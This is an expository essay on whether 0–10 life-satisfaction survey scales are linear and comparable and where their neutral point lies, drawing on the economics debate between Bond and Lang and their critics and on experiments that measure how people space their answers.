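# Life-satisfaction scales and the zero point of wellbeing: the economists' critique and the evidence

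## What a life-satisfaction answer measures and what a zero would require

Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. Governments and researchers usually measure it with one survey question. In *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommends that national statistical offices ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents choose a whole number from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected life-satisfaction data in nationally representative household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

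Analysts then average the answers, run regressions on them and add up WELLBYs. The campaign group World Wellbeing Movement (2026) put the average Briton at 7.51 out of 10. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021), which tells British officials how to count wellbeing in cost-benefit analysis, cites a study of a water company's customers in which a sewer flood inside the home lowered life satisfaction by an estimated 0.508 points. *The WELLBY*, from the charity evaluator Happier Lives Institute, defines one WELLBY as a one-point increase on a 0–10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year. The Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so a programme that lifts someone by 0.2 points for a year is worth £2,600. Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, puts the value of a WELLBY at £15,920 in 2024 prices.

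Economists have long disagreed about whether happiness can be measured. Bentham and Edgeworth took it to be a quantity. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins helped persuade the profession that nobody could measure other people's feelings and that economics could do without them. Michael Plant recounts this history in a working paper for the Happier Lives Institute. Some economists still hold that life-satisfaction answers only rank states, which would make an average of them meaningless. That dispute is separate from whether the scale contains a zero, a level below which a life is worse for the person than no life at all, though it is easy to assume that settling one question settles the other.

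### From feeling to number

A life-satisfaction survey collects people's reports of their satisfaction. The underlying state, which nobody observes directly, is called latent wellbeing, and the reporting function is the rule by which a person turns it into a number. *Can we trust wellbeing surveys* (Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, 2023) describes this rule as a series of thresholds along the latent dimension, so that a person answers 6 if their wellbeing is above their threshold between 5 and 6 and no higher than their threshold between 6 and 7. Wellbeing research depends heavily on two assumptions about these thresholds.

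Linearity is the assumption that the thresholds are evenly spaced, so that each one-point step on the survey scale represents the same increase in latent wellbeing. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, gives a simple example of how this could fail, in which each one-point step represents twice as large an increase as the step before. The move from 7 to 8 would then be sixteen times as large as the move from 3 to 4, and an analyst who counted each as one WELLBY would be badly wrong.

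Comparability is the assumption that the same answer means the same latent wellbeing for different people and at different times. Samuelsson and colleagues illustrate its failure with two respondents, Peter and Anna. Peter uses larger numbers than Anna at any given level of wellbeing, so if both answer 6, Anna is better off. The problem is harder to see in whole groups. When women report higher satisfaction than men, the answers alone cannot distinguish higher wellbeing from a tendency to choose larger numbers at the same level of wellbeing.

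The assumptions are independent. Peter and Anna might each space their thresholds evenly and still disagree about what a 6 is, while a whole population might share the same uneven scale. In a working paper, Plant compares the possible faults to bent measuring sticks and measuring sticks of different lengths. He also distinguishes two kinds of comparability, since two people's scales can have the same unit without having the same levels. For example, a rise of one degree is the same in Celsius and Kelvin, but 20 on one scale is a very different temperature from 20 on the other. Adding up *changes* across people requires only a common unit, but concluding from two averages that the English are happier than the Americans also requires common levels.

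HM Treasury lists both assumptions in a table of caveats. It uses "cardinality" to mean that a one-point change is worth the same to everybody, whereas economists more often use "cardinal" to mean that the steps on a scale are equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, describe the equal-interval assumption as untested wherever economists use ordered response scales.

### What each kind of scale allows

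In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed a classification of scales that shows what conclusions a set of numbers can support. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) restates it for working scientists. Each type of scale has a set of allowed transformations, which are ways of relabelling the numbers that would represent the same facts equally well.

| Scale | Allowed transformation | Example | What survives it |
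|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function f(x) | letter grades | who ranks above whom; how many fall below a given mark |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | also the relative size of gaps; which group has the higher average |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | length, duration | also "twice as much"; the relative size of totals |

In the technical sense, a statement is meaningful only if its truth doesn't change under any transformation the scale allows. For example, the rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and the two rises are still equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But "20°C is twice as warm as 10°C" becomes "68°F is twice as warm as 50°F", which is false. Celsius has equal steps, but its zero is a convention, set at the freezing point of water. "Twice as warm" is meaningful only on a scale such as Kelvin, where zero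 marks a real absence of the quantity being measured.

Comparisons of average ordinal scores can reverse when the numbers are relabelled, even if the answers stay in the same order. Suppose two people in one town both answer 5, and two in another answer 2 and 7. The first town has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Squaring every number keeps everyone in the same order, but the averages become 25 and 26.5, so the second town is now ahead. Such an order-preserving relabelling is called a monotonic transformation, and the change in which town is ahead is called a sign reversal. Fabian et al. (2024) summarise a 2019 critique by the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, who argued that different assumptions about the gaps between answers can flip the sign of many estimates in the happiness literature. Counting the people below a given answer avoids this problem. One person in the second town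 and nobody in the first is below 4, and after squaring the same person is the only one below 16.

Pedersen and colleagues apply the rule to a published claim that cash gifts raised happiness three times as much in lower-income countries as in higher-income ones. They object that the claim presumes a ratio scale, for which they find no evidence. That requirement seems too strict. A gain is a difference, so the constant b drops out, and the multiplier a cancels when one gain is divided by another. An interval scale is therefore enough, provided that people in both places use the same unit. Pedersen and colleagues doubt that happiness measures meet even this standard. The same reasoning applies to the flood estimate and to any WELLBY gained by improving an existing year of life.

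The economists' objection does apply to ratios of *levels*. The OECD recommends that statistical offices report one such ratio, between the most satisfied fifth of the population and the least satisfied fifth. If those fifths average 9 and 4.5, the ratio is 2. If the survey had numbered the same eleven boxes from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the averages would be 10 and 5.5 and the ratio about 1.8. Without a real zero, the ratio depends partly on the numbering.

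### Counting lives and adding them up

The zero that matters for welfare is the neutral point, the level at which living is exactly as good for the person as not existing. Linear reporting does not establish where that point is. If 3 were added to every answer in the flooding study, the estimated loss in life satisfaction from a flood would still be 0.508 points, because the regression's constant term would absorb the 3. Differences between people, changes over time and comparisons of gains would also stay the same under any such shift, so they cannot be used to locate the neutral point. Comparability does not locate it either. As Plant points out, two accurate Celsius thermometers agree at every level, yet zero degrees is arbitrary on both. Evidence that people report linearly, however strong, is therefore compatible with a neutral point at 0, 2, 5 or somewhere off the printed scale.

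If the neutral point were known, any further requirements would depend on whether the aim was to count the lives below it or to calculate total welfare.

Counting the people below the neutral point requires only that the scale rank levels of wellbeing correctly and that the neutral point mean the same for everyone. The steps on the scale can be uneven, because any increasing transformation leaves the same people below the neutral point. Answers need to be comparable between people only at that point. Peter and Anna may disagree about what an 8 is, and the count will still be right if the same answer marks neutrality for both.

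Calculating total wellbeing requires more than counting the people below neutral. The total adds up how far each person is above or below neutral, so it needs equal steps between scores, a unit that is the same for everyone, and a zero. An interval scale with a located neutral point is enough, because subtracting the neutral point from every score turns it into a ratio scale. Suppose three people answer 1, 4 and 8, and the neutral point is 3. With equal steps, their distances from neutral are −2, +1 and +5, and the total is +4. If each step below 3 is four times as large as a step above it, the distances are −8, +1 and +5, and the total is −2. One person is below neutral in both cases. Moving the neutral point to 5 and restoring equal steps also gives a total of −2, but now two people are below neutral. An error about spacing can therefore reverse the sign of the total without changing the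 headcount, while an error about the neutral point can make both wrong.

A headcount demands little of the scale, but random errors can bias it in a way they do not bias an average. Researchers sometimes argue that differences in how people use the scale are random and cancel out in a large sample. That is often reasonable for an average, although, as Plant notes, it does not make a non-linear scale linear. It is not reasonable for a count of a small minority. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are truly below neutral. If one in five of those 50 report a number above neutral, and one in 25 of the other 950 report a number below it, the survey finds 40 + 38 = 78 people below neutral instead of 50. The errors don't cancel because far more people are above neutral than below it.

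The OECD asks statistical offices to report the share of people who answer 4 or less as having "low life satisfaction". In the United Kingdom, 4.9% of adults were in this group in the last quarter of 2025, according to the ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026). The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report 2025* (2025) sets a "Happiness Poverty Line" at 5 and finds around 13% of people aged 16 and over at or below it. These are legitimate counts of people at or below a conventional mark, but neither mark is an estimate of where life stops being worth living.

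### The neutral point, the satisfaction midpoint and the printed 0

Three things can be taken for the zero on a life-satisfaction scale. The neutral point is the level at which living is neither better nor worse than not existing. The satisfaction midpoint is the level at which a person is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. Samuelsson and colleagues call this midpoint the "zero point", which can cause confusion with the other two. The printed 0 is just the lowest available answer.

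If a life is good for someone when their wellbeing is positive and bad when it is negative, then a life with zero wellbeing is neutral. This neutral point may seem to coincide with the midpoint of a life-satisfaction scale, where a person is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. The equivalent inference looks fairly safe for happiness. Plant, following the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, takes happiness to have a natural zero where a person is overall neither happy nor unhappy, although where that zero falls on a given survey scale is an open question. On the classical utilitarian view that wellbeing consists in happiness, that zero is also the neutral point.

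This step is less secure for life satisfaction. Samuelsson and colleagues give two reasons why respondents might place the neutral point of satisfaction at a different level from the point below which they would not want to go on living. First, people may not believe that satisfaction is all there is to their wellbeing. Someone disappointed with their life overall may expect to be happy on most days, and reasonably want more of them. Second, even people who accept life satisfaction as the measure of wellbeing could coherently set one standard for being satisfied and a lower one for wanting to go on, since part of that theory's appeal is that individuals set the standard for their own lives.

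The 0 printed on the scale is the weakest candidate for the zero point of wellbeing. On the OECD's scale it means "not at all satisfied". HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) contrasts this with the scale behind the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the standard unit of health economics, on which 0 does stand for being dead and some states score below it. The label at 0 also varies between surveys. Samuelsson and colleagues used "extremely dissatisfied", which makes halfway up the scale a natural place for a midpoint. The OECD's wording doesn't mention dissatisfaction, so it is less clear where someone who is equally satisfied and dissatisfied should place themselves. A midpoint found with one wording may not apply to the other.

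Some analysts have nonetheless set the neutral point at 0, so no respondent can report a life below it. Others have set it at 5, which implies that a vast number of people worldwide are living lives worse than nothing. The few surveys that have asked people directly put it between 0 and 5. Official data do not help, because the OECD's core module doesn't ask where the neutral point is. The module does ask whether the things people do in their lives are "worthwhile", but its guidelines caution translators that this does not mean whether life is worth living.

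The location of the neutral point matters when comparing better lives with longer ones. The Happier Lives Institute's example, from Samuelsson and colleagues, has two programmes. One raises 100 people from 6 to 8 for a year, which yields 200 WELLBYs wherever the neutral point lies. The other gives 100 people at 6 an extra year of life, which is worth 600 WELLBYs if neutral is 0 but only 100 if neutral is 5. The two programmes are equally valuable at a neutral point of 4, and above 6 the extra year would count as a harm. Frijters and Krekel (2025), in *WELLBY*, present the unit as capturing both the quality and the length of life, but an analyst can leave the zero unspecified only for the quality part.

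The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) mentions a second use, converting QALYs into WELLBYs. To do this, the Treasury discussion paper, which is marked as not government policy, values a QALY at £70,158 in 2019 prices. It assumes that a person without health problems is at about 8 on the satisfaction scale and that people are indifferent between living and dying at 1. One QALY then spans seven points, so a WELLBY is worth £10,023, the figure behind the low end of the Treasury's recommended range. An indifference point of 2 would give £11,693, and one of 0 would give £8,770. The Treasury's price for every one-point improvement therefore depends on an assumption about the zero, even when the size of the improvement can be measured without one.

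## Theory: when ordinal answers can rank two groups

Squaring every score changed which of two small towns had the higher average. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that almost every published comparison of average happiness can be reversed in a similar way, including those that use statistical models designed for ordinal answers. Their argument would hold even if everyone reported accurately and by the same rule, so long as levels of happiness can only be ranked.

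### What the answers establish without further assumptions

The General Social Survey, the main American source on happiness, asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". People who choose "pretty happy" are presumably not all equally happy. Bond and Lang therefore treat each answer as an interval on a continuous line of latent wellbeing, with a lower cutoff below "pretty happy" and an upper cutoff above it. The survey shows how many people are in each interval, but not where they are within it.

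Group A has a higher average than group B under every monotonic transformation only if A's distribution first-order stochastically dominates B's, meaning that at every level of wellbeing, the share of A at or below that level is no larger than the share of B. The same condition can be checked by ranking each group from least to most happy and comparing people at the same percentile. In *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, Goff (2022) writes the difference between two averages as a sum of these percentile gaps, each weighted by how much the scale stretches that part of the wellbeing range. Stretching the scale therefore cannot give B the higher average if every gap favours A, but it generally can if some gaps favour B and the scale is stretched enough in those places.

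In principle, survey answers could establish dominance with no assumption about the shape of the distributions. With three possible answers, Bond and Lang (2018) give the requirements in an empirical appendix with the same title as their article. Group A ranks above group B only if:

- nobody in A gives the lowest answer;
- nobody in B gives the highest answer;
- the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one.

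The lowest interval has no floor, so anyone from A in it could be arbitrarily miserable, and the highest has no ceiling, so anyone from B in it could be arbitrarily happy. The middle answer also needs a condition, because people who give it could be anywhere between the two cutoffs. Suppose 40% of A are "very happy" and 60% "pretty happy", while B is split evenly between "pretty happy" and "not too happy". B could still have the higher average. A's 60% might all be just above the lower cutoff, and B's "pretty happy" 50% just below the upper one. If most of the distance on the scale lies between those two clusters, B's average is higher, because 50% of B but only 40% of A are above the gap. This could not happen if 50% of A were "very happy".

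Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, prove the condition for any number of categories. For group A to rank above group B on a 0–10 scale, nobody in A may answer 0, nobody in B may answer 10, and for every k from 1 to 9, the share of A answering k or below can't exceed the share of B answering k − 1 or below. Real surveys almost never satisfy this. In the World Values Survey of 2010–2014, none of the 1,300 Malaysian respondents chose "not at all happy", but people in every other country used all four answers, including the top one, so Malaysia could not be ranked above any of them.

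### Why two normal distributions cross

Economists usually get around this by assuming a shape. The standard model, ordered probit, assumes that latent wellbeing follows a normal distribution in each group. The line has no natural units, so the analyst can set the lower cutoff at 0 and the upper cutoff at 1, then work out the mean and standard deviation from the share of people giving each answer. In a draft of the article, Bond and Lang (2016) use this example:

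| Group | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| B | 28% | 53% | 19% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

In a normal distribution, 20% of people are more than 0.84 standard deviations below the mean and 20% are more than 0.84 above it, so group A's cutoffs are 1.68 standard deviations apart. The cutoffs are also one unit apart, so the standard deviation is 1/1.68, or 0.59, and the mean is halfway between them. Group B's cutoffs are 0.88 standard deviations below the mean and 0.58 above it, and the same calculation gives the figures in the table.

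B has the higher mean, but its members are also more spread out. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the share of people below any level u depends only on (u − m)/s. The two groups therefore have equal shares below the level

u* = (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂)/(s₁ − s₂),

which is a finite number whenever the standard deviations differ. Here it is about −0.16, and 13% of each group lies below it. Further down the line than that, B has more people than A, so neither group dominates. The proof also covers the logistic distribution and any other unbounded distribution that two groups share except for its centre and spread. Equal standard deviations would rescue the ranking, but in large samples two estimates almost never coincide exactly. A test that fails to find a difference doesn't establish that there is none.

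To reverse the ranking, Bond and Lang replace each person's wellbeing X with −exp(−cX), where c is a positive constant. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the bottom of the line. At c = 1.75, each unit step down the line is about 5.8 times as large as the step above it. The normal distribution becomes a left-skewed lognormal, with a long tail of very unhappy people, and its mean is

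−exp(−cm + ½c²s²).

A larger spread lowers this mean, and B has the larger spread. The two groups have equal means at c = 2(0.60 − 0.50)/(0.68² − 0.59²), or about 1.75. B still has the higher mean at c = 1 (−0.69 against −0.72), but A has the higher mean at c = 2 (−0.75 against −0.77). When the group with the higher mean has the *smaller* spread, exp(cX) reverses the ranking instead, because it stretches the upper end of the line.

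The 2016 draft treats values of c up to 2 as plausible, a range that includes 1.75, because happiness would then be no more skewed than income. The comparison with income shows that the required distribution isn't bizarre, but it is weak evidence that happiness has such a distribution, since there is no particular reason for happiness to be spread out like income.

### Nine findings under other scales

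The 2018 appendix applies the method to nine well-known findings. The distribution-free condition fails in all nine, and Bond and Lang reject equal variances wherever they have the data to test for them. In their notation, c is negative for left-skewed distributions.

The best-known finding is the Easterlin paradox, that a country's average happiness doesn't rise as it gets richer. Assuming happiness is normally distributed, American data from 1973 to 2006 show that higher income per head goes with slightly lower mean happiness and a smaller spread. The relationship between income and mean happiness turns positive at about c = −0.68, which is much less skewed than the American income distribution. It becomes statistically significant at the 5% level at c = −2.25.

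Trade-offs are also sensitive to the scale. Under normality, one extra percentage point of unemployment in European countries lowers happiness as much as 1.73 points of inflation. This supports earlier research finding that the "misery index", the simple sum of the two rates, gives unemployment too little weight. But unemployment also increases the spread of happiness, and at c = 0.375 the ratio falls to exactly 1, which would make the misery index's equal weights correct. With left-skewed distributions, the ratio rises to about 2.1.

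Country rankings change the most. Nigeria ranks fifth of 59 countries if happiness is assumed to be normally distributed, first if it is skewed to the right (c = 1.72) and last if it is skewed equally far to the left. This much skew makes happiness in the average country as skewed as American wealth. Some countries hardly move. Uzbekistan is in the top eight and Iraq in the bottom ten under every assumed distribution.

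The skewness needed to reverse a finding varies a great deal, so findings that some transformation can reverse are not all equally doubtful. Never-married men overtake married men in average happiness at c = 0.32, where happiness is less skewed than income. The same reversal for women needs c = −2.69, which makes the distribution so lopsided that the mean for married women falls within its lowest 0.1%. Becoming disabled appears to raise average happiness only beyond c = 1.41, when happiness is far more skewed than wealth. Bond and Lang find it easy to believe that disabled people are less happy on average under a broad range of scales.

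All of these reversals assume that everyone uses the same cutoffs. This can't be tested with three answer options, but it can be partly tested with four or more. The analyst fixes each group's first two cutoffs at 0 and 1, estimates the rest, and checks whether they match across groups. Bond and Lang reject a match in every comparison they test, whether by age, year, country, marital status, parenthood or disability. In the country data, three of the five happiest countries, if happiness is normally distributed, are among the ten with the lowest threshold for answering "very happy".

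This is a joint test, so the failure could lie with the assumed family of distributions instead of the cutoffs. The test also can't detect when one group sets all its cutoffs higher by the same amount, because the model fits the data equally well with a lower mean for that group. Such a shift matters a great deal for counting people below a fixed level.

### What the replies assume

Two years before Bond and Lang's article, Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017) set out conditions under which relabelling the answers can reverse a comparison of averages or the sign of a regression coefficient. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) ask when relabelling can't do this. For each answer on the scale, they estimate how a factor such as income changes the share of people giving that answer or a lower one. Some relabelling can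 reverse the factor's effect on the average if these effects differ in sign, but none can if they all have the same sign.

In the American income data they do differ. As income per head rose, the share of "not too happy" people fell, but the share of "very happy" people fell about twice as fast. The paradox therefore disappears if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik consider that possible, but they find no relabelling that makes the positive relationship statistically significant.

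Their condition gives a different result from Bond and Lang's for groups A and B. B has fewer people in the bottom category (19% against 20%) and fewer in the bottom two combined (72% against 80%), so no relabelling of the three answers can put A ahead, yet −exp(−cX) does. The results differ because the two fitted curves cross at −0.16, inside the "not too happy" interval, where the survey doesn't record who is worse off than whom. A's eventual lead depends on a tail of very unhappy people in B, inferred from the normal curve. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals of this kind "highly speculative", which seems right for this example.

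Their own condition assumes that people who give the same answer have the same average wellbeing in both groups, which is also unobserved. Kaiser and Lepinteur offer some evidence that this matters little in practice. When they measured life satisfaction on both a discrete and a continuous scale, the regression coefficients were nearly identical. Relabelling alone is still a serious problem. In their replication of 73 economics papers on wellbeing, some relabelling could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates if the answers carried only ordinal information.

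Another reply is to compare medians instead of means. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) propose this in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, because the person in the middle stays in the middle under any monotonic transformation. Kaiser and Lepinteur credit the same point to later work by Bloem and Oswald. In the example, B's median stays above A's whatever the value of c. The mean and median of a normal distribution are equal, so Chen and colleagues argue that all nine of the findings Bond and Lang attacked still hold if reinterpreted as statements about medians.

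This works only if latent wellbeing is symmetrically distributed on some scale, the model allows for unequal spreads, and everyone shares the same cutoffs. The median person in both A and B answers "pretty happy", so the ranking of their medians depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Chen and colleagues also develop an estimator that drops the symmetry assumption, and they still find the Easterlin paradox in the American data when they use it. But medians can't replace means for every purpose. A programme that helped only the least happy tenth of a population would leave the median unchanged, and nobody can calculate total WELLBYs from medians.

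Liu and Netzer try to recover the missing information about where people are within each category from how quickly they answer. They reason that people answer faster when their wellbeing is further from the cutoff, since someone who is very happy doesn't hesitate between "happy" and "unhappy". Suppose that, by every point in time, a larger share of A than of B has answered "happy" and a smaller share has answered "unhappy". Then A's distribution lies wholly above B's, with no assumption about its shape. The method assumes that both groups share the same cutoff and that distance from it affects speed in the same way for everyone, though it tolerates some random variation.

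They tested the idea in an online survey of about 8,000 people. Respondents who later gave a more extreme answer to a follow-up question had indeed answered the original question faster, and the difference was significant in 25 of 28 comparisons. When a question had two possible answers, response times could be used to rank only some pairs of groups on overall happiness. With three answers, they couldn't be used to rank any, because someone in the middle category moves towards one cutoff as they move away from the other. That is discouraging for a 0–10 scale, which has nine middle categories. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) later used the same survey to test whether extra income adds less happiness for richer people. The data were compatible with this and clearly rejected the opposite.

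For randomised experiments, Goff allows each person to have their own reporting function, provided that it is unrelated to the treatment and the treatment doesn't change it. If the treatment affects everyone's wellbeing in the same direction, the difference in average answers reveals that direction. If it helps some people and harms others, even the sign of the average effect remains unknown.

Much of this dispute depends on whether happiness has a true scale. Kaiser and Vendrik assume that happiness is a felt intensity with a real magnitude. Bond and Lang describe it as ordinal, but add that their argument also holds if a true interval scale exists but is unknown. If a true scale exists, evidence about how people use the numbers could rule out the more extreme transformations. If happiness has only an order, there is no true scale for such evidence to reveal.

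Bond and Lang are open to economists agreeing on restrictions. They suggest a "Tolstoy assumption", that unhappiness varies much more than happiness, which would make the distribution of happiness left-skewed. One of their reasons is that left-skewed distributions remove several puzzling results, including the Easterlin paradox. Choosing a scale for that reason is risky, because the findings are then no longer independent evidence about the questions behind those puzzles.

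### The zero in these models

Bond and Lang's 0 is only the boundary between "not too happy" and "pretty happy". The fifth of group A below it answered "not too happy", which doesn't mean that their lives are worse than nothing. Benkert and colleagues likewise set their cutoff to zero "without loss of generality", meaning that any other number would do. Under the lognormal transformations, exp(cX) is positive for everyone and −exp(−cX) is negative for everyone. If 0 were the neutral point, the same survey answers would therefore imply both that all lives are worth living and that none are.

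The theorem also concerns averages, so it doesn't invalidate a headcount, which any monotonic transformation leaves unchanged. Benkert and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no answer identifies only one feature of the latent distribution, the share of people below the cutoff. That share gives an exact headcount of people below the neutral point only if the neutral point falls on a boundary between two answers. If it fell within the range covered by the answer 2, the headcount would include at least everyone answering 0 or 1 and at most everyone answering 2 or less. Both limits assume that people use the same cutoffs, which Bond and Lang's tests give some reason to doubt.

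Bond and Lang accept that tying the scale to an outcome, such as the probability of suicide, could in principle solve the problem of ordinality. But they warn, based on similar work on school test scores, that the conclusions may depend on the outcome chosen, and they ask why researchers wouldn't simply study the outcome itself. Such an anchor would set the distances between points on the scale. It would set the zero point of wellbeing only if some value of the outcome corresponded to neutral wellbeing, and no particular probability of suicide obviously does.

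## Behaviour and experiments: how people use the scale

In principle, relabelling the answers can reverse most comparisons of average happiness. How much this matters in practice depends on how people choose their numbers. Researchers have studied that choice by tracking what people do after they answer and by asking how far apart they think the numbers are.

### Satisfaction one year, departure the next

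In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Kaiser and Oswald used about 700,000 observations from annual surveys that follow the same people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their housing, partner or job in one year predicted whether they had moved, separated or changed jobs by the next. They also tested whether satisfaction with health predicted later hospital visits. They call all of these "get-me-out-of-here" actions.

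They first tested how well the answers predict such actions. One set of regressions used the satisfaction number, and another used a long list of socioeconomic variables, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. Both sets controlled for age, survey year and each person's general tendency to leave. The satisfaction number explained more of the variation in 9 of 12 comparisons, though often only slightly more. For German house moves, the adjusted R² was 0.091 with satisfaction and 0.089 with the socioeconomic variables. Satisfaction explained less for Australian house moves and for hospital visits in Britain and Australia, even though the socioeconomic list contained no objective measure of health.

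These results are strong evidence that people don't answer at random. They don't establish that the points on the scale are equally spaced, because answers that only ranked people correctly could also predict well.

The shape of the relationship is more relevant to how the scale's points are spaced. The probability of leaving generally fell as satisfaction rose, and most of the graphs were close to a straight line. Separations were the clearest exception in the UK data. There was also some convexity, meaning a one-point difference in satisfaction went with a larger difference in departures at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Kaiser and Oswald found that allowing for curves added little explanatory power. They conclude that people can apparently use a reliable numerical scale for their feelings, although nobody knows how they do this.

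### What a straight line establishes

Each graph combines the effect of latent satisfaction on the number a person gives with its effect on their chance of leaving, and nobody observes either effect separately. A straight line shows that the two effects have the same shape. It shows that reporting is linear only if the chance of leaving is also linear in latent satisfaction.

Suppose true job satisfaction runs from 0 to 100 and people report its square root, so that someone at 49 answers 7. Suppose also that the chance of quitting is 30% minus two percentage points for each unit of that square root. A graph of quitting against the answers would then be a straight line, even though the step from 0 to 1 would represent one unit of true satisfaction and the step from 9 to 10 would represent 19.

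There is no strong reason to expect departures to fall linearly with satisfaction. People usually leave a job when an alternative is better by enough to justify the trouble of moving. How many leave at each level of satisfaction therefore depends on their alternatives, and the relationship would be linear only if those alternatives were evenly distributed. Kaiser and Oswald's mathematical model implies only that departures fall as latent satisfaction rises. This supports the view that higher answers reflect higher satisfaction, which few critics dispute.

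The convexity is ambiguous for the same reason. The steps at the bottom of the scale might be larger, or unhappy people might react more strongly to each unit of dissatisfaction.

Pedersen and colleagues call Kaiser and Oswald's conclusion "unwarranted". They imagine a survey that asks people how many Beach Boys records they have bought. The number would predict arthritis and heart disease, because older people have bought more, but nobody would call it a measure of health. They also point out that the height of a stack of identical blocks is linearly related to its mass, although a ruler and a balance measure different things.

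The records example seems a little unfair, because the surveys asked people directly about their satisfaction and there is no comparable reason to think that the answers are about something else. The blocks example is more useful, but it doesn't entirely favour the critics. A ruler would be a good way to compare the masses of these stacks, because each block adds the same height and the same mass. But nobody has independently shown that each unit of satisfaction changes the chance of leaving by the same amount.

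Bond and Lang made a similar point about school tests before Kaiser and Oswald's paper appeared. Test scores correlate with later wages, employment and education, but economists still regard them as ordinal measures of achievement. A correlation with good outcomes is therefore not evidence that a scale is interval.

The best reply on Kaiser and Oswald's behalf is that the same pattern appears for both homes and jobs in three countries with different housing markets and labour laws. If people's reporting were strongly curved, their departures would have to be curved in a matching way each time, which would be quite a coincidence. This is a reasonable argument against very large distortions, but it is weaker if people choose their number partly by considering how much they want to leave. Their answers would then follow the desire to leave in every part of life, however that desire relates to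 satisfaction.

### The case for treating the scale as roughly linear

Plant argues in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (2024) that scales can be more or less close to linear, so the choice between "ordinal" and "cardinal" is a false one. He thinks researchers should ask whether the likely departures from linearity are large enough to change their conclusions. In his view, Bond and Lang show what would follow if people used the scale in a strongly non-linear way, but give no evidence that people do.

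He also gives a reason to expect linear reporting. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, he treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers try to be understood. Someone who wants to convey their feelings accurately therefore has good reason to use equal steps. People could arrive at a common scale this way without instructions, though the argument doesn't show that they do.

Plant reviews three pieces of evidence on linearity:

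- In 2008, Oswald asked people to mark their height on a line running from "very short" to "very tall", relative to others of their gender, and then measured them. The correlation was 0.8 and the relationship was effectively linear.
- In 1991, van Praag asked people to place labels such as "bad", "not bad" and "good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000. They tended to space them about equally.
- In 2007, Krueger and Schkade asked people about their feelings twice, a week apart. The answers changed by about as much for happy people as for unhappy people. If the top steps represented far larger differences in feeling, the happiest people's answers should have changed less.

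Each of these arguments requires a further assumption. The height test is relevant only if people rate feelings as they rate height, and the evenly spaced marks on Oswald's line might have encouraged people to space their answers evenly. The third argument assumes that real changes in feeling are equally large for happy and unhappy people. The three studies are consistent with one another, but none measures the gaps between life-satisfaction answers.

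### Asking people about the gaps

Kaiser and Lepinteur tried to measure those gaps directly. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they report surveying 578 Americans and 549 Britons online that April. Respondents first rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with 0 and 10 fixed at its ends and a slider for each number in between, and moved the sliders to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions so that the layout wouldn't suggest an answer. Respondents had to spend at least a minute on the task, and a practice exercise checked that they understood it.

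Kaiser and Lepinteur summarise each person's spacing in an index, C. They take the ten gaps between neighbouring numbers, calculate their standard deviation and divide it by the largest value it could have:

C = SD(gaps) / maximum possible SD(gaps).

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap covers the whole line. Plant's doubling scale, on which each step is twice as large as the one before, has a C of about 0.51.

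Their preferred estimate of the average C, based on the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, is 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187). About 36% said they had meant the spacing to be exactly equal, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5. The results reject exact linearity but also count against the extreme distortions that some reversals require.

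Kaiser and Lepinteur describe departures of this size as mild. They are mild compared with the doubling scale, but they aren't trivial. If each step were 20% larger than the one before, C would be about 0.17, and the last step would be about five times as large as the first. Randomly placed sliders give an average C of only about 0.3.

The estimate also depends on how the researchers treat careless answers. They correct for people who didn't move the sliders far enough from their starting positions. They also ask people whose spacing was nearly equal whether they meant it to be exactly equal, and set C to 0 for those who say yes. The average for the two countries ranges from 0.149 to 0.198, depending on the combination of checks and corrections.

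Other methods give similar or lower figures:

| Method | Average C |
|---|---|
| Sliders, preferred estimate | 0.174 |
| Telling a random group to treat the scale as linear, then comparing their answers with everyone else's | 0.119 |
| Asking people to rate the size of each gap separately | 0.124 |
| Comparing ratings of height with actual height, in two surveys | 0.137 and 0.140 |
| Comparing ratings of weight with actual weight, in two surveys | 0.171 and 0.235 |

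All the confidence intervals, including those for height, exclude zero, so this newer version of Oswald's test shows a small departure from linearity. The agreement between the methods is reassuring because they could go wrong in different ways. For example, people describe their own scale in the slider task but not in the comparison with a group told to use equal steps.

For anyone who accepts that happiness has a true scale, these experiments are the best available evidence on its likely shape.

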